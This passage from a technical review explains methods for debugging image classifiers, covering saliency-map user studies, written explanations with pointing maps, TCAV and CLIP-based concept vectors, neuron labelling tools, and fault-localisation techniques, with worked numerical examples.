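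Adebayo and colleagues then asked 54 people, most of whom had some experience of machine learning, to act as quality testers for a company that sells dog-breed classifiers. The participants saw photographs, the predicted breeds and saliency maps, and rated from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely) whether each classifier was ready to sell. The saliency maps came from three methods, including SmoothGrad, which averages gradient maps over noisy copies of the image. These are the median ratings for three of the classifiers.

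| Classifier | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Relies on the background | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Trained on random labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

People rejected the classifier trained on random labels, the one whose last layer was random, and the one tested on unfamiliar breeds mainly because their predictions were wrong. The classifier that relied on the background was tested on photographs with the same backgrounds as its training photographs, so its predictions presumably revealed little about the problem and people had to rely on the maps. Most noticed that the maps highlighted an unexpected part of the image, but they were less sure what to do about it, and some still recommended the classifier. With integrated gradients, the average rating was slightly higher for this classifier (3.05) than for the normal one (2.81).

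The participants could easily check the predictions because they had a guide to the breeds. Adebayo and colleagues say that people might rely more on maps in a field they don't know. The background was also an obvious fault, whereas in a 2022 study Adebayo and others looked at signals that users have no reason to suspect.

### A sentence and a pointing map together

Written reasons could separate explanations that a saliency map can't, since "because of the ripples" and "because of the blue" are different explanations even if they refer to the same pixels. In 2018, Park and colleagues built a system that produces both a sentence and a map for the same answer. They collected two datasets to train and test it.

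VQA-X has 32,886 question-answer pairs about photographs, with 41,817 written explanations. Park and colleagues avoided questions such as what colour a banana is, because people find the answers hard to justify, and chose ones that annotators thought a child under nine could not answer. They also included pairs of similar photographs for which the same question has different answers, so that a system could not succeed by giving one fixed reason per question. ACT-X has 18,030 photographs of 397 activities, with three explanations per photograph. For some of the test images, annotators also marked the regions that best justified the answer.

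The system works in four steps:

1. An encoder turns the photograph into features on a 14 × 14 grid, and another network turns the question into a vector. (For ACT-X there is no question.)
2. The answering model combines the two and gives each grid cell a weight, with all the weights adding up to 1. This is an attention map. The model takes the weighted average of the features and picks an answer.
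3. The explanation model combines the image, the question and the chosen answer, and computes a second attention map. This is the pointing map that the user sees.
4. A text generator receives the features weighted by the second map, together with the question and the answer, and writes the sentence one word at a time.

The system is not shown where to point during training, so it learns the pointing map only because better pointing helps it reproduce the human sentences. The map also improves the system's sentences. Judges compared these with human ones for images that the system had answered correctly, and rated 45.1% of the VQA-X sentences and 38.2% of the ACT-X sentences as equal or better. Without the map, the figures were 40.1% and 21.4%.

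Park and colleagues also tested whether the explanations help people recognise errors. Participants saw the image, the question, the correct answer and the explanation, but not the system's answer, and guessed whether the system had been right. It had been right in half of the cases.

| Explanation shown | VQA-X | ACT-X |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.5% |
| From a system trained on plain image descriptions | 66.5% | 72.5% |
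| Sentence from a system without the pointing map | 61.5% | 76.5% |
| Sentence and pointing map | 70.0% | 80.5% |

The full explanation raised people's accuracy at judging whether the system was right by 12.5 percentage points on VQA-X and 29 on ACT-X. But the generator is given the system's answer and produces a sentence to fit it. In one of Park and colleagues' examples, the system wrongly predicts "vacuuming", points at an object that resembles a vacuum cleaner, and generates a matching sentence. If the screen shows the correct answer, "mowing lawn", anyone can tell that the system was wrong. The test therefore shows that the sentence is consistent with the answer, but people could do just as well if the sentence had nothing to do with how the system reached that answer.

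### Are the written reasons faithful?

There is good reason to doubt that the written reason describes the computation in step 2, because the generator learns from human justifications and its training never compares the two. If the answering model recognised mountain biking entirely from the colour of the hillside, the generator would still learn to mention the bicycle and the path, because the annotators did.

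The pointing results support this suspicion. Park and colleagues compared both attention maps with the regions that people had marked. On ACT-X, the rank correlation was 0.39 for the pointing map but only 0.01 for the answering model's map, the one that actually helped to choose the answer. On VQA-X, the figures were 0.34 and 0.22. Park and colleagues present this as an improvement in locating the evidence, and it is one if the aim is to find what a person would point to. For debugging, it means that the user sees a more human-looking map than the one behind the answer. (Attention maps are not complete accounts of a computation either, so the gap is a warning sign, not a measure of unfaithfulness.)

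VLMs that can write text can give both an answer and a reason, so they don't need a separate generator. This removes one source of mismatch, but the model has still learned from human-written text, and a reason written after the answer may be only a likely continuation of that answer.

An engineer can test a stated reason by changing the image. Suppose a VLM says that a photograph shows a waterbird "because it has webbed feet". The engineer removes the feet and asks again, then restores them, replaces the lake with a forest, and asks once more. If the answer changes only when the lake is replaced, the stated reason probably left out what mattered most. The engineer can also add a cue that should be irrelevant, such as a watermark, and check whether the stated reasons mention it when it changes the answer.

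Neither test is conclusive for a single image. If the answer stays the same after the feet are removed, the bill may have been enough on its own, and the reason would be incomplete but not false. An edit can also change the answer because the result looks unnatural. Sundararajan and colleagues raise the same concern about tests that alter a photograph's pixels: the score may drop because the network was not trained on anything like the altered image. Repeating the test on many images and making equally large edits elsewhere would reduce both problems.

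### Debugging models that take images and text

If the faulty model itself takes both images and text, an error may come from the image, the text, or the way the model combines them. *MultiViz* (Liang, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) is a tool that separates these possibilities in four stages.

The first stage shows which words and which parts of the image mattered, using methods such as gradients. The second looks for interactions between them. If a model merely adds up evidence from a word w and an image region r, as in 2w + 5r, the effect of the region is the same whatever the word is. If the model computes 3wr, the effect depends on the word. The second derivative distinguishes the two cases:

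∂²f/∂w∂r = 0 for 2w + 5r, and 3 for 3wr

When Liang and colleagues take this derivative for the word "birds" and every part of a photograph, the highlighted parts are the birds. The third stage examines individual features in the model's last layer before the output. It shows what activates each feature in the current example and which other examples activate it strongly, so that a person can name it. The fourth stage fits a simple linear model that shows how much each feature contributes to the answer.

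Liang and colleagues tested whether people could predict a model's answers, including wrong ones, from these displays. For LXMERT, a model that answers questions about photographs, people were right 55.0% of the time with the first stage alone and 81.7% with all four. For a model that predicts film genres, accuracy rose from 50.0% to 65.0%. Each condition had only three people, each with 20 examples. Liang and colleagues also cite a 2018 study by Chandrasekaran and colleagues, which concluded that existing explanations did not make a question-answering model's failures more predictable.

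In another experiment, ten people sorted errors into failures to perceive the image or text, failures to connect the two, and failures in the final prediction. For LXMERT, their agreement rose from 0.14 without the tool to 0.60 with it, on a scale where 1 is perfect. But there were no correct answers to compare theirs with, and people who see the same display may agree on the same mistake.

The most convincing result is a real bug in how LXMERT answers questions about colour. Liang and colleagues looked at the five features that were most active when the model made errors, and found that two of them responded to colour questions. The model did especially badly with blue. When "blue" was either the correct answer or the model's answer, the model was right only 5.5% of the time, and these failures made up 8.8% of all its errors. In the examples they show, the model answers "orange" for something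 blue and "blue" for something orange.

That pattern led them to the source code. Computers usually store a colour as three numbers, for red, green and blue. A widely used version of the software that prepared images for LXMERT had reversed their order, which turns a typical orange, (255, 165, 0), into a bright blue, (0, 165, 255).

Liang and colleagues say that the tool located the fault in the final prediction stage, because the model seemed to identify the objects and connect them to the question correctly. But the bug was in how the images were prepared before they reached the model. The name of the concept was a better clue than the stage. A saliency map for one of these errors could have highlighted the right object without showing that its colour was wrong.

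## How can a network's internal features be put into words?

Liang and colleagues found LXMERT's colour features by looking at examples, which is slow when an embedding has hundreds of unnamed numbers. Some faster methods start with a word and look for the matching direction in the embedding space, while others start with a feature and look for a word.

### Concept vectors from example images

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced a method called Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), in which the user defines a concept with photographs. For "striped", it works like this:

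1. The user collects images of striped things and a set of random images. Thirty images per concept were enough in one experiment.
2. The network processes both sets, and the user records its activations (the values of its units) at a chosen layer.
3. A linear classifier learns to separate the two sets of activations. Its boundary is a flat surface, and the vector at right angles to that surface, pointing towards the striped images, is the concept vector v.

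The next step measures how the score for a class changes when the activations z move a little way along v:

S = ∇h(z) · v

Here h is the class score as a function of z. Gradient maps use the same kind of derivative, but for one pixel at a time. The TCAV score is the share of a class's images for which S is positive. If moving towards "striped" raises the "zebra" score for 80 of 100 zebra photographs, the TCAV score is 0.8.

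The TCAV score counts only the sign of a concept's effect on each image, not its size, so a concept that adds a tiny amount to every zebra's score still gets 1. The problem is worse just before a linear head like the one in Hu and colleagues' ResNet18, because the gradient there is the same for every image and the TCAV score can only be 0 or 1.

A set of random photographs also produces a vector, but a meaningless one. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with different random images, and keep a concept only if its scores differ consistently from 0.5. This test removed a result that had made "dotted" look important for zebras in one layer of a network.

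To test TCAV, researchers wrote captions onto photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, and trained four networks with different proportions of wrong captions. They then tested the networks on photographs without captions, where a network could do well only by using the picture. For cabs, every network relied more on the picture than on the caption, and the TCAV scores matched this. For cucumbers, reliance on the picture grew as the proportion of wrong captions rose, and so did the picture's TCAV score. When 50 people judged two of these networks from saliency maps, they correctly identified whether the picture or the caption mattered more only 52% of the time, about the same as guessing.

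That is good evidence that TCAV can detect what a network uses, although there were only two candidates and the researchers knew both in advance. TCAV's main practical drawback is that every new concept needs new photographs, which bring their own associations. For example, when Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by their similarity to a "CEO" vector, pinstripes ranked first.

### Concept vectors from captions

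A VLM removes the need for example photographs. With CLIP, the embedding of a sentence about water can serve as the concept vector for water. The wording shifts the vector slightly, so researchers write K captions for the concept and average their embeddings:

t = (1/K) Σₖ CLIP_text(captionₖ)

*Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment* (Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues, 2023) uses templates from the original CLIP paper, such as "a bad photo of the ..." and "art of the ...". For a setting such as "in a tree", it also inserts the name of every ImageNet class, so that the average text embedding isn't tied to one kind of object. Encoding thousands of short phrases takes seconds.

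The resulting vector is in CLIP's space, so an engineer can't yet compare it with an embedding from the bird classifier. The two embeddings may have different numbers of coordinates, and even if the numbers match, the first coordinate of one is unrelated to the first coordinate of the other.

### The map from a vision model to CLIP

Moayeri and colleagues found that a very simple map often connects the two spaces well. Let zᵢ be the vision model's embedding of image i, and cᵢ be CLIP's embedding of the same image. The map has the form Mz + d, where M is a matrix and d is a vector. The best M and d minimise the average squared error over n images:

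L(M, d) = (1/n) Σᵢ |Mzᵢ + d − cᵢ|²

This needs no labels or captions, only images that both models can process. Setting the derivative with respect to d to zero gives

d = c̄ − Mz̄

where c̄ and z̄ are the average embeddings. Substituting this into L leaves only differences from the averages, and setting the derivative with respect to M to zero gives

M = [Σᵢ (cᵢ − c̄)(zᵢ − z̄)ᵀ] [Σᵢ (zᵢ − z̄)(zᵢ − z̄)ᵀ]⁻¹

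The first bracket measures how CLIP's numbers vary with the vision model's numbers. The second corrects for correlations among the vision model's numbers. This is ordinary linear regression, provided the images are varied enough for the inverse to exist. Moayeri and colleagues approximated the solution by gradient descent, with six passes through the ImageNet training images.

The researchers chose a linear map because a more flexible one could change the meaning of the embeddings. They also tried training the map to classify ImageNet photographs instead of matching CLIP's embeddings. Zero-shot accuracy improved by about 5% on tasks related to ImageNet but fell by about 11% on unrelated ones, such as recognising textures. A map trained that way can discard anything that doesn't help separate the ImageNet classes, including background concepts an engineer might want to find.

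One measure of the map's quality is R², the share of the variation in the target model's embeddings that the map predicts on new images. R² was above 0.6 for many of the tested pairs of models. A direct check of the concepts used RIVAL10, a dataset of ten classes with 28 annotated attributes. With a ResNet-50, a larger relative of ResNet-18, the concept scores predicted the attributes with an AUC of 0.8. They predicted parts of objects best and colours worst.

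Most models could barely recognise digits through the map, and CLIP struggled too. Most of them did beat CLIP at naming plain patches of colour, but that test had only 11 images, one for each colour.

Hu and colleagues use the same kind of map to separate encoder errors from head errors.

### Reading a concept's strength

Once the map is in place, the strength of a concept is the cosine similarity between the mapped embedding and the concept vector:

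strength = cos(Mz + d, t)

In the following invented example, both spaces have two dimensions. A photograph of a gull on a lake has the embedding z = (1, 2). The first row of M is (2, 1), the second is (1, 1), and d = (−1, 1). The mapped embedding is then

Mz + d = (2 + 2 − 1, 1 + 2 + 1) = (3, 4)

Suppose the captions give the vectors (5, 0) for "water" and (4, 3) for "forest". All three vectors have a length of 5, so

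cos(image, water) = (3 × 5 + 4 × 0) / 25 = 0.60

cos(image, forest) = (3 × 4 + 4 × 3) / 25 = 0.96

"Forest" scores much higher, even though the photograph shows a lake. The problem comes from comparing an image with text. The calculation is correct, and the map may be too.

### The gap between images and text

Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) explain in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* that CLIP's image and text embeddings lie in separate cones. The image embeddings all point in roughly one direction and the text embeddings in another. CLIP's training makes genuine image-text pairs more similar than mismatched ones, which doesn't require the two groups to overlap.

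To see how the gap distorts a comparison, write an image embedding as the average image plus whatever is particular to this one, μ_I + a. Write a text embedding in the same way, as μ_T + b. Their dot product is

(μ_I + a) · (μ_T + b) = μ_I · μ_T + μ_I · b + a · μ_T + a · b

Only the last term compares what is specific to the image with what is specific to the text. The term μ_I · b favours some concepts over others by the same amount for every image.

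Suppose the average image in the example is (2, 6) and "water" and "forest" are the only two concepts, so the average text is (4.5, 1.5). The term μ_I · b is then 8 for "forest" and −8 for "water". The last term is 3.5 for "water" and −3.5 for "forest", which correctly puts "water" higher but is too small to offset the effect of μ_I · b.

Canizales and colleagues correct for the gap by mean-centring. They subtract the average image embedding from each image embedding and the average concept embedding from each concept embedding, then compute the cosine between the results. In the example, the image becomes (1, −2), "water" becomes (0.5, −1.5) and "forest" becomes (−0.5, 1.5).

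| | Water | Forest |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine before centring | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| Cosine after centring | 0.99 | −0.99 |

(The two values are exact opposites only because there are two concepts. A longer list would give a wider range.)

After centring, a negative strength means that the image points away from the concept, relative to the average. The values also depend on which images and concepts were averaged, so strengths from different collections aren't directly comparable.

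Fitting the map doesn't close the gap between CLIP's image and text embeddings, because the formula for d makes the average mapped embedding equal to CLIP's average image embedding, not its average text embedding.

### Naming single neurons

Concept vectors require somebody to think of a concept, such as "water", before looking for it. *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) starts from the neurons instead. It takes a network, a collection of unlabelled images and a list of words, usually the 20,000 most common in English. It records how strongly a neuron responds to each image, uses CLIP to score every word against every image, and labels the neuron with the word whose scores best match the neuron's responses. For example, if a neuron responds most to photographs of lakes and rivers, and "water" scores highest on the same photographs, the neuron is labelled "water".

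The way of measuring the match makes a large difference. In one test, plain cosine similarity found the right label for 15.9% of neurons, compared with 95.0% for the measure that Oikarinen and Weng prefer. That measure considers only the 100 images to which the neuron responds most, and is roughly

score(word) = log P(word | top images) − log P(word)

The second term penalises words that would fit the top images of almost any neuron.

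The 95% figure comes from a test on the final layer of a ResNet-50, where each neuron stands for one ImageNet class and the correct label is known. The word list contained only the 1,000 class names. Oikarinen and Weng also checked 500 randomly chosen hidden neurons, which have no official label, and judged the descriptions a good match for 65.5% of them. The lower figure is the better guide for debugging because an engineer already knows what the final-layer neurons stand for.

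Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, give each neuron a vector as well as a label. Their method takes a network, a dataset and a model such as CLIP:

1. For each neuron, it finds the images that activate the neuron most. Thirty were enough on ImageNet.
2. It crops each image to the part that matters for the neuron, using a method that traces credit back through the network.
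3. It embeds the crops with CLIP's image encoder and averages the results.

An engineer can then search the neurons by typing a word such as "watermark". The credit-tracing method also estimates how much each neuron contributed to a particular prediction, which CLIP-Dissect does not do.

Dreyer and colleagues used this to examine how a ResNet-50 recognises oxen. Some of the important neurons matched reasonable concepts such as curved horns, but others matched palm trees, carts and Indian people, who often appear with oxen in ImageNet. To test these, the team generated pictures of the suspicious concepts without an ox. When the pictures showed only one concept, their "ox" scores were easy to tell apart from those of real ox photographs (AUC above 0.98). When they combined all three, the AUC fell to 0.91, and "ox" was among the network's top five answers more than half the time. So the network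 does use these concepts, but they have much effect only when several appear together.

Both methods work poorly on a neuron that responds to unrelated things, such as the earlier example that responds to lakes and car windscreens. CLIP-Dissect gives it only one word. SemanticLens averages the crops, and the average of a lake and a windscreen may not be close to either. Dreyer and colleagues partly address this by splitting a neuron's crops into two groups and scoring how different the groups are.

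### Turning a whole embedding into sentences

*TExplain* (Taghanaki, Khani and colleagues, 2023) describes the whole output of a classifier's encoder for an image, instead of one neuron. A small translator network converts the classifier's features into input for a language model. Only the translator is trained, on about 14 million captioned images. To explain an image, TExplain generates 1,000 sentences from its features and keeps the most frequent words, which reduces the influence of made-up details that appear in only a few sentences.

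Most of the tests checked whether the words fit the image. Human raters counted how many of the top ten words matched what they saw. In another test, the team applied TExplain to the internal vectors of an image generator and compared the results with ordinary captions of the finished pictures. The average cosine similarity was about 0.85 over 26 categories. This shows the translator can recover content from a vector, but a good captioning system would also pass without revealing anything about the classifier.

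On Waterbirds, "water" was much more prominent than "bird" in the sentences for the training set's waterbirds, and the two were more balanced in the test set. Taghanaki and colleagues treat such patterns as signs of a shortcut. But most of those training photographs do show water, so an encoder that recorded the scenery accurately would give the same result even if the head did not use that information. Their evidence of a shortcut in an ImageNet classifier is more direct. TExplain produced "tree" and "branch" for birds, and the classifier still predicted types of bird when the bird was hidden and only the branches remained.

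The translator also learns from captions that people wrote, and the language model tends to produce words that often occur together. If "train" makes "track" likely, "track" may appear even if the classifier's features don't contain it. Taghanaki and colleagues recommend further checks for this kind of bias.

### Does the model use a concept that can be read from its embedding?

Even if the bird classifier's embeddings of its training waterbirds all have a high strength for "water", the classifier may not rely on water. Dreyer and colleagues make the same point about linear probes, simple classifiers that detect a concept in a network's activations.

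Take an embedding with two numbers, one for the bill and one for water, and two possible heads:

Head A: waterbird score = 2 × bill + 0 × water

Head B: waterbird score = 2 × bill + 5 × water

Water is equally easy to read from the embedding in both cases, but only head B uses it. Methods that examine only the encoder, including concept strengths, labels for hidden neurons and TExplain's sentences, cannot distinguish the two classifiers.

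TCAV can distinguish them because it takes the derivative of the class score. Along the direction (0, 1), the score changes at a rate of 0 for head A and 5 for head B. An engineer can run a similar test with a concept vector t that comes from captions. In the vision model's own space, t · (Mz + d) rises fastest along Mᵀt, so the engineer can check how the class score changes in that direction.

The result depends on how well the direction represents the concept. If most of the example photographs of water also contain a waterbird, the concept vector might be (0.6, 0.8) instead of (0, 1). Head A's score then changes at a rate of 2 × 0.6 = 1.2, so water seems to affect the score when it doesn't. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that vectors for related concepts often overlap, and suggest training a vector to separate one concept directly from another. Canizales and colleagues note that sensitivity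 to a concept doesn't show whether the concept was necessary for the prediction. They test this by erasing the concept from the embedding.

Another approach is to train a new head that takes only concept strengths as input. Moayeri and colleagues did this for RIVAL10 by training a linear layer on the 28 attribute scores, and it reached 93.8% accuracy. Because the layer is linear, each concept's contribution can be calculated exactly. When this classifier mistook a truck for a ship, "blue" contributed most to the "ship" prediction, apparently because of the sky. However, this explains only the new classifier, and the original head may have made different mistakes for different reasons.

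The map can also miss a concept that matters, since an R² of 0.6 leaves 40% of the variation in CLIP's embeddings unexplained. It can even add a concept that the encoder never recorded, because regression uses any correlation that improves its predictions. If ducks usually appear on water in the images used for fitting, the map can predict the "water" part of CLIP's embedding from a duck's bill, so a duck on grass would get a high score for water. Hu and colleagues' method for locating faults assumes a high-quality map, so it's worth first checking the concept scores against some labelled images, including ones that break the usual associations.

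A limited vocabulary causes a different error. Some concept on the list always scores highest, even if the network relies on something the list lacks, such as the sharpness of an X-ray. SemanticLens reduces this risk by leaving a neuron unlabelled if no concept matches it better than an empty caption does. In the ox example, Dreyer and colleagues inspected the unlabelled neurons by hand and found the ones for Indian people, palm trees and watermarks, which the original word list had missed. Those neurons were the most useful for debugging. TExplain has no fixed list, but it learns its words from captions, which rarely mention sharpness.

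The most difficult case is a bias that CLIP shares with the network. Web captions that mention gulls often accompany pictures of the sea, so CLIP's vector for "waterbird" may partly represent water. A classifier that relies on water would then appear to recognise waterbirds, and the agreement between the two models would look like confirmation. Switching to another VLM may not help if its training data has the same pattern. A better precaution is to test CLIP on photographs that separate the two concepts, such as gulls on grass and lakes without birds.

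## Can a fault be traced to one part of the network?

Several research groups have taken statistics that software engineers use to find faulty lines of code and applied them to a network's layers, neurons and weights. Hu and colleagues use CLIP for the simpler task of determining whether an error comes from the encoder or the head.

### Counting which neurons are active when the network fails

In ordinary software, spectrum-based fault localisation runs a program on many tests and records which lines of code each test uses. A line is suspicious if failed tests use it often and successful tests rarely do. Eniser, Gerasimou and Sen (2019), in *DeepFault*, applied this idea to neurons. They count a neuron as active on an image if its output is above a chosen threshold, and then compute a suspiciousness score. Two of their formulas are

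Tarantula = (F₁/F) / (F₁/F + S₁/S)

Ochiai = F₁ / √(F × (F₁ + S₁))

F is the number of images the network gets wrong, and F₁ is how many of those the neuron is active on. S and S₁ are the same counts for images the network gets right. In the following invented example, a network gets 20 of 100 images wrong.

| Neuron | Active on wrong images (of 20) | Active on correct images (of 80) | Tarantula | Ochiai |
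|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16 | 20 | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| B | 20 | 80 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| C | 5 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

Neuron B is always active, so its activity can't be used to tell which images fail. Tarantula ranks C first because C is active only on errors, even though it is inactive on 15 of them. Ochiai ranks A first. Eniser and colleagues also tried a third formula and found that none of the three was clearly best.

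The team tested the rankings indirectly, because nobody knows in advance which neurons of a trained network are bad. They took correctly classified images, altered them slightly to make the most suspicious neurons more active, and measured how many the network still got right. For one network that reads handwritten digits, accuracy fell to 20% with Ochiai's top ten neurons and to 75% with ten random ones. The results were less consistent for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. In the largest of those networks, accuracy was 62% with Tarantula's top ten, 88% with Ochiai's and 91% with random neurons.

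These results show that the top-ranked neurons can strongly influence the output, but not that they caused the original errors. Forcing up the activity of an influential neuron could spoil correct predictions even if that neuron was well trained.

Hashemifar, Parsa and Kalaee (2023), in *Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks*, object that DeepFault treats neurons individually and needs an arbitrary activation threshold. Their method still uses an activation threshold, but it scores only the neurons that contributed most to each decision and links the most suspicious ones from layer to layer into a pathway. They report a fault detection rate of 96.75% on altered images, compared with 89.90% for DeepFault. Their method reached only 60.61% with a simpler technique for altering the images, so the score seems to depend heavily on how the images are altered and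 not just on the choice of neurons.

### Changing a layer and running the network again

Counting activations reveals only a correlation between a neuron and the errors. A more direct approach, mutation-based localisation, changes part of the network and checks which answers change. Ghanbari, Thomas and colleagues (2023), in *Mutation-based Fault Localization of Deep Neural Networks*, built a tool called deepmufl that uses 79 kinds of change, such as halving a neuron's weights or replacing its activation function, which computes the neuron's output from its inputs. One of the tool's formulas scores each change as

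suspiciousness = wrong answers affected / (wrong answers affected + correct answers affected)

A layer's score is the highest score given to any change made to it. The assumption is that changing a faulty layer mostly affects answers that were already wrong, while changing a sound layer mostly spoils correct ones.

In their worked example, a two-layer network has to tell whether three lengths form a triangle, and it gets four of six test cases wrong. These are four of the 12 changes they tried.

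| Change to one neuron | Wrong answers affected (of 4) | Correct answers affected (of 2) | Suspiciousness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1: halve the weights | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Layer 1: replace the activation function | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Layer 2: halve the weights | 2 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Layer 2: replace the activation function | 3 | 0 | 1 |

In the example, layer 2 ranks first, and the top change listed for it points to the programmer's mistake, which was choosing the wrong activation function for that layer. Correcting it raises accuracy from 33% to 67%.

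Ghanbari and colleagues tested deepmufl on 109 bugs from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers ask for help. The tool ranked the buggy layer first for 53 of them when it used a formula that counts only answers that switch between right and wrong. DeepDiagnosis, which monitors training for warning signs, detected 30. When deepmufl tried only a random half of the changes, it ran in half the time and still found 49. But all of these bugs were mistakes in a network's design, such as a missing layer. The bird classifier's reliance on water comes from its training photographs, not its design.

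### A comparison of fault localisation tools

*Fault Localisation and Repair for DL Systems* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2025) compared four specialised tools with GPT-4, a general language model that is now several generations old, on 22 faulty programs. Researchers had deliberately introduced a single fault into each of 13 programs, and the other nine came from Stack Overflow. The table shows recall, the share of the known faults that each tool reported.

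| Tool | Recall with one accepted repair | Recall with alternative repairs |
|---|---|---|
| DeepFD | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Neuralint | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| UMLAUT | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| DeepDiagnosis | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4 | 0.84 | 0.91 |

For the last column, the team searched for other changes that worked at least as well as the known repair, and found an average of 69 for each deliberate fault and 28 for each real one. They then compared each tool's answer with the repair it matched best, so adding alternatives could only raise recall. Even so, DeepFD's score doubled, which suggests earlier tests had counted many useful answers as wrong.

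GPT-4 has a large lead, with some caveats. It gave about six or seven suggestions per program, and fewer than half of the fault types it named were correct. Its recall on the nine real programs was 0.62 with one accepted repair. Those programs had been public for years, so GPT-4 may have been trained on some of them.

All five tools searched for mistakes in the program that trains a network, such as a wrong learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights during training). Kim and colleagues excluded deliberate faults in the training data, and they did not test DeepFault or deepmufl. The comparison therefore does not show how well any tool would find the cause of the bird classifier's errors.

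### Why a suspicious neuron does not identify the failing images

Even a correct ranking of neurons gives a developer little to act on. *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization* (2026) describes a search that narrows from a suspicious layer to a suspicious neuron. In its example, one candidate for repair is the weight Conv5_3.weight[128, 256, 1, 1]. A repair program can adjust this weight, but a developer can't tell from it whether the network fails on gulls in forests or on dark photographs. The method in *ArchRepair* (2021) selects a larger unit, the block of layers with the most suspicious neurons, and has the same limitation.

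Suspiciousness formulas discard this information when they add up images. Neuron A in the earlier example was active on 16 errors. These might all be gulls in forests, or they might be eight gulls and eight badly lit ducks. In *CAFD*, Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah and Briand (2026) point out that one fault can cause many failures, so two sets of 100 errors may have very different numbers of causes. They estimate the number of faults by grouping misclassified images with similar features.

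A suspicious neuron may also be working properly. Suppose neuron A responds to trees. It is active whenever a gull appears in a forest, and the network often mislabels those gulls, so neuron A's score is high. But it detects the trees correctly, and the mistake is in how much weight the head gives them.

A faulty weight can also look harmless. *Arachne* (2019) describes a repair method that searches the weights of the final layer. One of its two criteria is forward impact, a weight multiplied by the activation that feeds into it. Like integrated gradients, forward impact gives water a score of zero when an image contains none. The water weight therefore seems irrelevant to a gull in a forest, even though the network mislabels the gull because it relies on water to recognize gulls.

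### Using CLIP to separate encoder errors from head errors

Hu and colleagues, who don't rank neurons, used a ResNet18 that sorts photographs from RIVAL10 into classes such as trucks, ships and birds. The network was pretrained on ImageNet, and the team then trained its head on RIVAL10's 21,000 training images. It got 163 of about 5,000 test images wrong, an accuracy of 96.73%.

For each of these errors, they get two labels from CLIP. One is CLIP's ordinary zero-shot label for the photograph. For the other, they take the ResNet18's embedding of the photograph, use the affine map to carry it into CLIP's space, and find the class caption closest to it there. They then apply this rule:

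1. If CLIP mislabels the photograph itself, they leave the image out.
2. If CLIP labels the photograph correctly but the mapped embedding gets a different label, they attribute the error to the encoder.
3. If the photograph and the mapped embedding both get the correct label, they attribute the error to the head.

For example, the ResNet18 misclassified two photographs of ships that CLIP labelled correctly. The mapped embedding of one was closest to "frog", which makes the mistake an encoder error. The mapped embedding of the other was closest to "ship", but the network classified the photograph as "dog". Its embedding evidently contained enough information to identify a ship, and the head failed to use it.

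When an image has both kinds of error, Hu and colleagues count the case as an encoder error, because changing the encoder would require a new head anyway.

CLIP labelled 145 of the 163 misclassified photographs correctly. The rule attributed 61 of those 145 errors (42%) to the encoder and 84 (58%) to the head.

The evidence for a head error is stronger than for an encoder error. CLIP's captions, combined with the map, act as a second head on the same embedding. If this second head gives the right label, the embedding can support a correct answer. A wrong label doesn't establish an encoder error, because some other head might still succeed on that embedding.

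### Concept predicates and semantic heatmaps

To find which concepts are involved in the errors, the team compares concepts in pairs. A concept predicate such as metallic > ears is true of an image if the image's mapped embedding has a higher cosine similarity to "metallic" than to "ears". RIVAL10 has 18 annotated concepts, which gives an 18 × 18 grid of 324 predicates, called the semantic heatmap. The following invented example shows part of the grid for one photograph of a truck, where 1 means the row's concept scores higher than the column's.

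| Concept (similarity) | Wheels | Tail | Metallic | Ears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheels (0.24) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Tail (0.23) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Metallic (0.22) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Ears (0.18) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For a single image, the heatmap only ranks the concepts, so it doesn't show how far "wheels" is ahead of "tail".

A summary heatmap covers a group of images, and each cell contains the share of the group for which the predicate is true. A differential heatmap compares two groups cell by cell:

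difference = |share in group 1 − share in group 2|

If wheels > tail is true of 90% of correctly classified trucks and 50% of misclassified ones, its cell in the differential heatmap contains 0.4. The cell for tail > wheels also contains 0.4 (ignoring ties), so half of the heatmap duplicates the other half.

The method also needs a list of the concepts that matter for each class. For trucks, the list is wheels, text, metallic, rectangular, long and tall. Comparing each of these six with each of the other 12 concepts gives 72 relevant predicates. A network that represents trucks sensibly should satisfy most of them.

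### What the heatmaps show about trucks

The ResNet18 correctly classified 474 of the 502 trucks in the test set. Most of the relevant predicates held for most of these 474, but metallic > tail, text > tail and text > horns often failed. Hu and colleagues conclude that the network has trouble recognising text and telling "metallic" from "tail".

The gap between CLIP's image and text embeddings is another possible cause, because Hu and colleagues did not correct for it by mean-centring. The gap affects differential heatmaps less, because any constant advantage for "tail" applies to both groups.

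Of the 28 misclassified trucks, CLIP labelled 22 correctly, and the rule attributed 8 of these errors to the encoder and 14 to the head. Hu and colleagues compared each group with the correctly classified trucks and found a mean difference across all 324 predicates of 0.115 for the encoder errors and 0.077 for the head errors. They expected the smaller difference for head errors because a heatmap describes the encoder's output, which should look more normal when the head is at fault.

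The relevant predicates showed a clearer contrast. For the encoder errors, ten had differences between about 0.25 and 0.45, and eight of those involved wheels or text, such as wheels > tail and text > horns. For the head errors, only two differences were above 0.2. The team suggests that the network has particular difficulty with images containing wheels or text, and that developers could look for more such images to retrain it, but they did not test this.

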